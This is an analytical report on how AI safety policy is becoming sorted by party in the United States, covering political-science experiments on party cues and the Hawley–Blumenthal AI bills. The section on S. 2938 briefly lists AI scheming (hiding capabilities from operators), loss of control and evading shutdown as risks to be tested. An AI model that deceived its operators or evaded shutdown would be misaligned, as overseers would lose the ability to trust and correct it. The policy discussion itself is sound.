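# Partisan Sorting and the Bipartisan Appeal of AI Safety in the United States

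## What it means for AI safety to become a party issue

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. In American politics, the term mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The gravest concern is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it.

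Concern about AI risk had supporters in both parties when it reached Washington. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* described AI safety as a rare issue on which the two parties in Washington had found some agreement. By mid-2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS found that views on AI in Congress largely tracked party lines. These descriptions can both be right, because "party issue" has several meanings and legislators' views can differ from voters'.

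### What advocates ask for, and why they want both parties

The demands range from mild to drastic, with testing and reporting requirements near the mild end. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working in September 2026 on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. A related demand is incident reporting, which would require a developer to tell the government when, for example, its model breaks into another company's systems. The governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that independent testing and incident reporting seemed to have support in both parties (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

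Licensing goes further, since a developer would need the government's permission to build or release certain models. *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, lists licensing among the movement's core aims, along with treaties and controls on computing power. A pause goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic Representative Greg Casar want to halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Basu reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison. A legislator can vote for incident reports and think a pause absurd, so a count of who "supports AI safety" means little unless we know which measure they support.

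Advocates want support from both parties partly because of the number of votes needed to pass a law. Because of the filibuster, most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to proceed. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls bipartisan cooperation a crucial first step for that reason. The latest example it gives is a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to assess and monitor AI systems. The president can veto a bill that passes Congress, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

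Presidents can act without Congress, but these actions are easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked several Biden-era directives in January 2025, as the law firm Akin recounts in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Both presidents also collected voluntary promises from the industry. Biden had them from 15 companies before Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Trump signed an accord with technology executives in September 2026 under which companies agreed to work with independent auditors, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

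Advocates also sometimes need votes to stop a bill. Federal preemption overrides or blocks state laws, so a federal AI law with weak standards and strong preemption could leave less regulation in force than no federal law at all. Senators of both parties rejected a bar on state AI laws in 2025, but the idea keeps coming back. A 2026 House bill with one sponsor from each party combines national safety guidelines with preemption.

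*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar or hour), describes a worst case in which one party opposes every AI safety measure and little hope remains of averting the danger. But the post also notes that both parties widely support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders, even though guns are as partisan an issue as any. Some AI rules would therefore probably survive a party split, and how harmful the split would be depends on how many rules one thinks are necessary.

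Not everyone in the movement wants to court both parties. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that the left already distrusts AI and its makers, that the right offers nothing comparable, and that safety advocates have missed a chance by holding back from the left. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* had already answered that Republicans hold power and that their support will matter even if they lose it. That answer is strong for Congress, where the filibuster means most bills need votes from both parties, but weaker for a state that one party governs alone.

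### Sorting, polarization and identity markers

Partisan sorting happens when people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. Issue polarization is a widening gap between the parties' positions, which can occur with or without sorting. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, distinguishes the two using a hypothetical electorate of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and a similar example works for AI.

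In a hypothetical group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, each person rates a rule that would require safety tests for frontier models, from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for). At the start, 40 Republicans and 60 Democrats favor the rule. Nobody feels strongly, so every supporter gives it a 6 and every opponent gives it a 4.

In one scenario, the electorate sorts. Thirty Republican supporters turn against the rule and thirty Democratic opponents come to support it, but opinions stay as mild as before. In another, opinion hardens from the same starting point. Nobody changes sides, but every supporter moves from 6 to 9 and every opponent from 4 to 1.

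| | Start | After sorting | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in favor | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Democrats in favor | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Average Republican rating | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average Democratic rating | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Average rating, all 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| People whose party one can guess from their side | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

The electorate as a whole never moves. Half of it favors the rule throughout, and the average stays at 5.0. The gap between the parties grows from 0.4 to 1.6 points in both cases, so a survey that gave only the two party averages could not tell sorting from hardening. The bottom row can. After sorting, someone who guesses "Democrat" for each supporter and "Republican" for each opponent is right nine times in ten, up from six. (Fiorina keeps the word "polarization" for opinion that moves away from the middle across the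 whole public. In that usage only the last column shows any.)

The sorted column would look the same if people had kept their opinions and changed parties. Fiorina reports that most of the evidence so far suggests people adjust their positions to fit their party, although one study of abortion found more party-switching. Sorting can also happen without anyone changing their mind, as older voters die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. AI has been a live issue in Washington for only a few years, too short a time for this replacement to explain much.

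Fiorina's larger claim, that the American public has sorted without polarizing, is contested. The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, argues that the theory that political elites drive polarization is deeply flawed, and points instead to changes in society, such as growing racial and ethnic diversity. AI has no such long social history, so party leaders seem more likely to start a partisan divide over it than they may have been in older disputes.

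A sorted position becomes a partisan identity marker when it signals which party a person belongs to and people hold it partly for that reason. This idea rests on a view of partisanship as a social attachment. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, compared partisans to sports fans rather than to bankers deciding where to put their money. Using national election surveys from 1972 to 2004, Mason found that the alignment of party with ideology had raised bias, activism and anger more than it had made positions extreme.

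The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that it can be quite rational for an individual to let a party decide what to believe about a physical danger. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but holding the wrong opinion among close friends and colleagues can do that person serious harm. Kahan also shows how to detect a survey question that measures identity. When asked whether humans developed from earlier species, religious Americans gave the scientific answer far less often than non-religious Americans with the same grasp of science. The difference disappeared when the question began with "according to the theory of evolution", because religious respondents knew the theory but had answered the plain version according to their identity.

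Voters can sort by party on AI regulation without the issue becoming a mark of party identity. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman 2025) finds that partisans have divided across whole policy domains rather than issue by issue. A Republican who dislikes most business regulation may dislike AI regulation for the same reason, without knowing what party leaders think of it. If many Republicans did so, there would be a clear party gap on AI rules.

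### Belief, rules and trust

A party can also disagree with safety advocates because it doubts that the risk is real, opposes a given rule, or distrusts the people who raise the alarm. In September 2026, prominent figures on the right gave an example of each. Trump denied the risk in a post that called AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, objected mostly to the remedy. Basu reports that Johnson offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution" but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, criticized the companies giving the warnings, arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down on their own. Many accelerationists, people who want AI built as fast as possible with few rules, see the companies' warnings as a ploy to lock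 in regulations that suit them.

The best early evidence that Republicans and Democrats can disagree about regulating AI without disagreeing much about its effects is a survey of local government officials in 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but the two groups had fairly similar views about what AI would do. By 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported government regulation too. The survey is old, and local officials are not typical voters, but it gives a reason not to assume that a partisan gap over regulation reflects a gap over risk.

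Distrust of AI companies can lead some people to want strict rules for the companies and others to dismiss the companies' own warnings. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 74 percent of Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies, but that figure alone doesn't indicate which response is more common.

### Four tests of an identity marker

No single test is enough. General dislike of regulation could satisfy the first one below without help from party identity.

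1. Party predicts the position better than other traits do. The rivals include age, sex, education and religion. Climate change shows how high the score can go. In a national sample from 2014, Kahan found a correlation of 0.65 between people's left-right outlook and their view of the risk from global warming, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Party and ideology correlated with each other at 0.64. A person's view of the climate thus revealed their politics about as well as the standard measures of politics reveal one another. AI could fall well short of that and still pass. The wording of the questions matters a lot here, since people who have never thought about an issue will still answer a pollster.

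2. Supporters move when their leaders move. A signal from a party or its leaders about which position to take is a party cue. According to Fiorina, politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public follows, sometimes slowly. Convention delegates had begun to divide over abortion before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to line up behind them. Timing is not proof, though. An alarming AI incident could move leaders and voters at once. Better evidence comes from a leader who reverses course, or from an experiment that shows a leader's position to some people and withholds it from others.

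3. People infer party from the position. In an interview, Stanford News' *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist*, Fiorina observed that a single issue position now gives away a person's party more reliably than it did a generation ago. The invented electorate puts numbers on this, with guesses right 60 percent of the time before sorting and 90 percent after. But the test is whether people actually make the guess, and they may make it wrongly. Most Americans believe the public has polarized, which Fiorina thinks is a mistake. If Republicans came to think that worry about AI was a Democratic trait, some might drop the worry even though plenty of their neighbors shared it.

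4. Voters match their politicians. Often they don't. The party platforms of 2012 were poles apart on abortion, while ordinary partisans were far less neatly divided. AI may be similar: NOTUS notes that Republican and Democratic voters alike mostly oppose AI data centers near their homes, whatever their representatives say. Where politicians have split and voters have not, the division so far belongs to the political class.

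### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, dated in the U.S. Code notes on CustomsMobile.
- December 2024: A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats publishes its report, with 89 recommendations by the count of the House Science Committee (2026).
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
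- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", as quoted by Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strike a bar on state AI laws, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.
- Mid-2026: A Republican and a Democrat introduce a House bill that combines national AI safety guidelines with preemption, NOTUS reports.
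- 14 September 2026: Trump publishes the "hoax" post, Solender reports.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and technology executives sign a voluntary AI accord, The Straits Times reports.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- December 2026: Members of Congress preview their plans on AI safety for the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Newsweek reports.

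## How people come to follow their party on a new issue: theory and experiments

Most people have never worked out a position on safety tests for frontier models, and most probably never will. According to the standard account in political science, voters divide by party on an issue after politicians take different positions on it. Attentive voters notice first, and others gradually follow. A rival view holds that voters could divide over AI without politicians taking sides on it first, because people will judge it by what they already think of regulation, business and experts. Political scientists have run many experiments that bear on this question, though few of them concern AI.

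### From politicians to voters

Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) traced how politicians and then voters divided by party over race. In the 1950s voters had trouble telling the parties apart on civil rights, because each had supporters and opponents of it in Congress. The politicians then separated as the 1958 elections brought in many liberal northern Democrats and, in 1964, the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Voters came to see a difference between the parties, and over the following years their own views lined up with it. Carmines and Stimson thought that most issues fade before ordinary voters learn where each party stands.

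In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller explained why attentive voters are the first to follow their party on a new issue. A message changes someone's mind only if that person receives it and then accepts it. Receiving it takes attention to politics, and accepting it depends partly on whether it comes from one's own side, which people who ignore politics often can't tell. Attentive voters therefore share the consensus most firmly while the leaders of both parties agree. Once the leaders split, attentive voters split the most and inattentive ones barely move. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* summarizes research with a similar finding, that where party leaders openly disagree, the gap between Republicans and Democrats tends to be wider among college graduates than among people with less education. Graduates are better at recognizing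 a party cue and at arguing for the position it points to.

An early sign of sorting on AI would therefore be a party gap that is wide among people who follow AI news and narrow among everyone else. That gap could take some time to show up in national averages.

Matthew Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort* (2009), argued that clearer differences between politicians let voters see which positions go with which party, and that voters then mostly changed their views to fit their party. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once to test whether voters choose candidates by their positions or adopt the positions of candidates they already favor. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore fought over whether to invest Social Security money in the stock market. Lenz found that people who already favored Bush came to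 support the idea, and he found little movement toward Bush among people who already supported it.

The first of these steps seems to have happened for AI, but only part of the second. *How new issues become polarized* found that early AI policy lacked established party cues, but Trump's "hoax" post of September 2026 was a very clear one. Many voters still see little difference, however. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any policy in the survey. The figure was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans.

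### The case that AI will fold into older divisions

The political scientist Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 19* that "AI will probably not invent new ideological divides. It will activate familiar ones." Saunders compares AI to trade and immigration, which split the public along existing lines. On this view, someone who already distrusts federal agencies and credentialed experts can distrust a new agency staffed by AI experts without a cue from Trump. Carmines and Stimson also allowed for this possibility, since they counted some new issues as extensions of old conflicts.

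The absorption view fits several findings besides the sorting by whole policy domains that Schmidt and colleagues described. Pew's Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that the two parties were equally concerned but differed on regulation. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that beliefs about how AI affects workers and consumers already divide voters along party lines. This divide could matter at elections because, as PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* explains, people who think a technology unfairly harms some group tend to back politicians who promise to stop the harm.

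How far AI policy is absorbed into existing partisan disputes may depend on the goal of each rule. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries. Support was weaker for correcting bias and for having AI portray society as it ought to be. Ideology made more difference to views on that last goal in the United States. "Safety" here meant measures such as blocking instructions for weapons, which is narrower than preventing catastrophic AI risk. Still, a safety bill that also regulates bias would probably be drawn into the existing fight over content moderation, which a bill about weapons might avoid.

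The economist Arnold Kling takes the absorption view further, arguing that AI matters politically only to college-educated Democrats and that their hostility to it joins the "Omnicause", Kling's term for a bundle of activist causes on the left. Kling suggests that they are hostile because AI threatens the value of a college degree. Saunders likes this explanation but admits that it doesn't fit the age pattern well, because older white Democrats drive the party's dislike of AI, while younger Democrats with degrees more exposed to AI are slightly friendlier to it. Some Democrats may simply dislike the people who own AI companies.

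Saunders replies to Kling that AI divides donors, staff and policy experts across party lines, but doesn't yet divide ordinary voters this way. The Democratic donor Reid Hoffman and Bernie Sanders, for example, are far apart on AI. Saunders says voters could divide too if unemployment rises by about two points and AI gets the blame, or if anger over data centers and electricity bills keeps spreading. If either happens and voters still haven't sorted on AI within an election cycle or two, Saunders would conclude that the new division never existed outside the donor class. Kling predicts that by 2028, anyone who makes a pro-AI statement at the Democratic convention will be booed out of the hall.

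The weakness of the absorption view is that AI fits several older divisions at once, and these imply different positions. A Republican could see a testing rule as red tape, as a check on big technology companies, or as a defense against China. Party leaders can influence which of these comes to mind, so they keep a good deal of power even when people absorb an issue into old conflicts.

### What a leader's position does

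The influence of party is hard to test because party and ideology usually favor the same position. If a Republican supports a tax cut that Republican leaders also support, either loyalty or conviction could explain it. Trump made a cleaner test possible by taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his actual statements in a survey of about 1,300 Americans. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, one group answered policy questions with no mention of Trump, another first learned of a liberal position he had taken, and a third first learned of a conservative one. The issues included guns, abortion, health care and the minimum wage.

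Many people moved toward Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics moved most. Conservatives became more willing to support a liberal policy after hearing that Trump supported it. A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, notes that Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama's positions influenced Democrats, though less strongly.

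Barber and Pope's result for people with little knowledge is consistent with Zaller's theory, despite his expectation that inattentive voters would move least, because their experiment gave everybody the cue. Outside an experiment, inattentive voters often never hear it. The result is therefore better evidence of what voters would do if they knew Trump's view of AI than of what they are doing now.

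Trump may also be an unusually strong messenger. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomized test that POLITICO and the pollster Public First ran in late 2025. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed. On some measures, Trump's backing had more than double the effect of endorsements from other Republican lawmakers. Nobody paid the $65, so the dollar figure deserves little weight, but the ranking implies that a Republican senator who favors strict AI rules is a weaker cue than a Republican president who mocks the danger.

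People follow cues from a whole party too. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook tested support for an energy law and found that people judged the same law partly by which party had endorsed it. This effect weakened when the researchers asked people to form an accurate opinion or told them that some members of each party supported the law. It did not weaken in the same way when both parties endorsed the law as united blocs. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a bill with a few sponsors from each party is much easier to arrange than a consensus.

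Party opposition can shift opinion as much as party support. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on a hypothetical American trade agreement, varying the parties' positions on it. Approval fell when people learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party backed it. An AI rule could likewise lose Republican votes merely because Democrats champion it.

In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi and colleagues played people immigration speeches by Obama and Trump, along with an actor's recordings of the same speeches. The leaders had more influence than the actor only when they delivered an unexpected message to members of their own party. If this carries over to AI, a Republican leader who warns of catastrophic AI risk could sway Republicans more than a Democratic leader who gives the same warning could sway Democrats.

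COVID-19 is the closest recent parallel, since it was also a new danger and experts asked the public to accept restrictions. In March 2020, 89 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support was higher. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran ten experiments with 85,191 people between 2020 and 2022 to see which messages worked.

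In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, researchers told some of 14,946 respondents that a well-known person endorsed vaccination. Trump's endorsement raised Republicans' intention to get vaccinated and lowered Democrats'. By April 2021 the researchers were testing only people who were still unvaccinated, and endorsements from Obama and Joe Biden now reduced intentions in both parties. One possible reason is that the Democrats who were still unvaccinated had only weak ties to their party. Some factual messages about contagion and vaccine effectiveness had no effect, but those that worked moved strong Republicans and strong Democrats by similar amounts. These experiments measured intentions, which are easier to change than behavior.

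### Why arguments still work

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, give good reason to think that some arguments for safety rules can still reach Trump's voters after he has called AI risk a hoax. In September 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters, asking each for an opinion on five of 24 policy issues. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. The study used 48 such arguments in total.

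*Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, an article by Rand and Tappin from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives waterboarding as an example. Some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Others read the same paragraph but were also told that Trump had endorsed waterboarding. The argument persuaded both groups about equally. Across the 24 issues, leaders' positions changed people's opinions, often more than the arguments did, but didn't make people less receptive to the arguments. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalyzed the data and got the same results.

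Barber and Pope's result is compatible with Tappin and colleagues' because the effects of a leader's statement and an argument add up. Suppose half of each party supports a testing rule for AI. An argument for the rule raises support by 5 points among people who read it, and a statement by Trump against it lowers support by 8 points among Republicans but doesn't change it among Democrats. If everyone sees both, 47 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats support the rule. The argument raises support equally in both parties, but Trump's statement still creates an 8-point gap. If his statement had also made Republicans ignore the argument, their support would be 42 percent, but Tappin and colleagues found no evidence of such an effect.

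Safety advocates can therefore expect a party gap when a president is hostile to their cause, but that is a poor reason to stop talking to Republicans. The size of the gap depends on how often people hear each side, and exposure is more lopsided in real politics than in the experiment. Respondents saw their leader's position stated without arguments. Outside the experiment, partisan media repeat such positions for months and supply arguments for them, while a voter might come across the case for AI testing only once.

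### Messages and messengers

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer are the best-known proponents of moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading about pollution as contamination, an appeal to purity, than after reading the usual appeals to preventing harm. Similarly, in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument stressed patriotism, and liberals supported military spending more when it stressed fairness. An argument for AI safety aimed at conservatives might stress protecting families or the nation.

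Reframing may be less effective on catastrophic AI risk, because the dispute is not mainly about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-running interview show. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. These findings may not apply to voters, since those who have no forecast may respond more readily to values.

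Research on climate messages gives another reason not to expect too much from tailoring messages to each party. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found significant party differences in only 12 of 90 tests, so most messages had about the same effect in both parties, and none raised donations.

Attacks on the messenger seem to weaken persuasion more than a leader's disagreement does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot tried to correct a misconception. Warning people that the chatbot was politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Tappin and colleagues found no such loss when a leader took the opposite side. If the same holds for human messengers, an opponent of AI rules would gain more by convincing Republicans that safety researchers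 are partisans than by just stating a contrary view.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others did neither. The researchers measured engagement, such as whether anyone clicked on the links. Stories and expert information both increased engagement by about the same amount. The experiment shows what gets a legislator's office to open a document on AI, but not what would win the legislator's vote.

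### Experiments on AI, and the missing one

The closest large experiment on AI and political messages is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement about AI, automation and the economy that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among people who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, although only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

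The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and vice versa. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why parties, which look for issues that divide the public, had given AI so little attention. But the statements named no party or politician, they dealt with jobs and growth, and people read them before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. The result resembles what Baxter-King and colleagues found for plain facts about vaccines. It leaves open whether adding Trump's name would affect views on AI as it did views on vaccines.

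*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a survey experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating it. Another experiment, reported in *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), did involve party. Trump first appointed Jerome Powell to chair the Federal Reserve and Biden reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe Powell as either president's choice. Among people whose view of Powell this changed, learning that the other party's president had appointed him raised support for handing decisions to AI by over 45 percent. This suggests that Americans are more willing to let AI make decisions when the alternative is a political opponent. It does not show whether they would fear AI less if their own president told them to.

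No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given participants a party's or Trump's position on AI risk or AI regulation. Two recent designs come close, but neither includes party in its treatments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies whether a proposed rule aims at safety or innovation and whether a government or a company wrote it. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial that asks people to reflect on an economic or a cultural identity before they divide $100 among four organizations.

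The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Trump signed the accord on independent auditors two weeks after the hoax post. Researchers could repeat Barber and Pope's design with true statements on both sides. Some Republicans would see the hoax post, some would read about the accord, and some would see neither. Half of each group would also read an argument for mandatory safety tests. Everyone would then answer separate questions about the danger, the tests and the companies, because Trump might change one of these opinions and not the others. Questions about regulating banks or chemical plants would show how much of any party gap is about regulation in general. Democrats should take part too, in case Trump's words push them the other way.

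| What to look at | If Republicans follow Trump on AI | If AI folds into older divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who see the hoax post | Worry and support for tests fall | Little change |
| Republicans who read about the accord | Support for audits and tests rises | Little change |
| Best predictor of views on tests among people who see no statement | Party, even among people with the same views on other regulation | Views on regulation in general |
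| Party gap among people who see no statement | Widest among those who follow AI news | Similar at every level of attention to AI |

The sample would have to be large, particularly to find out whether Trump's words make the argument for tests less persuasive. Wang calculates that a comparison with 200 people in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) between two effects. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 × (0.56 / 0.2)², or roughly 3,100 Republicans, and detecting 0.1 would take about 12,500. Tappin and colleagues eased this problem by asking each person about five issues, and a study of AI could do the same with several rules, from incident reporting to licensing. It should also question the same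 people again some weeks later, since a party divide requires opinions that outlast the survey.

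## Case study: Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat from Connecticut, have worked together on AI since 2023. Their partnership is one of the first places to look for evidence that AI safety still has real support in both parties. Both were state attorneys general before entering the Senate, which may be why so many of their AI bills rely on lawsuits and penalties.

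### The 2023 hearings and the licensing framework

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023, so Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In May the two questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who suggested that a new agency license the most capable AI systems. In July they heard Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, warn that within two or three years AI could let many more people carry out biological attacks.

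That September they published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue.

Congress never voted on the framework. The senators had already introduced a narrower bill that would deny AI companies the legal immunity websites have for what their users post. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which received Hawley and Blumenthal's main AI safety bill in September 2025.

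### Bills on children, workers and liability

Hawley has introduced at least six AI bills with Democrats since mid-2025, three of them with Blumenthal.

| Introduced | Bill | Democratic partner | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Blumenthal | Let people sue companies that train AI on their data or copyrighted work without consent |
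| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Blumenthal | Make developers of frontier models take part in federal testing |
| September 2025 | AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin | Treat AI systems as products, so that people can sue over harm |
| October 2025 | GUARD Act | Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors |
| November 2025 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner | Make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs due to AI |
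| October 2026 | AI Agent Accountability Act | Chris Murphy | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents |

The GUARD Act has made the most visible progress. The bill would bar companies from offering anyone under 18 AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal relationship. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged minors in sexual conduct or urged them to harm themselves, as Senator Josh Hawley's office explains in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, by a vote of 22–0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

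That vote came despite opposition. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley described a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups find some of the bill's language too broad. Katie Britt of Alabama, another Republican lead sponsor, asked the leaders of both parties for a quick floor vote, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

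The AI LEAD Act would make an AI developer liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused harm, including emotional distress. Senator Josh Hawley's office compares this to parents' right to sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and sees no reason to treat AI differently. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, that the cost of such precautions would make American companies less competitive with those in other countries.

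### What S. 2938 requires

Most of these bills deal with familiar harms, such as lost jobs or abusive chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is the pair's main bill on catastrophic AI risk. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. This requirement could quickly leave the law out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

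The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program, which would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers:

- loss of control;
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", which means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do;
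- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

Attempting any of these also counts. The testers would include teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers, and these teams would try to get past a model's safeguards. Independent outsiders would also assess the systems where feasible.

Parts of this definition would be hard to apply. Loss of control includes any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions, so a customer-service chatbot that ignored an instruction to be brief would technically qualify. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model tries to evade shutdown, but the clause on labor markets is harder to test because a model's effect on jobs depends on what employers do with it after release.

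Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, covering standards, licensing, monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and possibly a new agency, and then update it at least once a year. The 2023 framework had proposed licensing outright, but S. 2938 only requires the department to make recommendations about it. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

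### One developer under the bill

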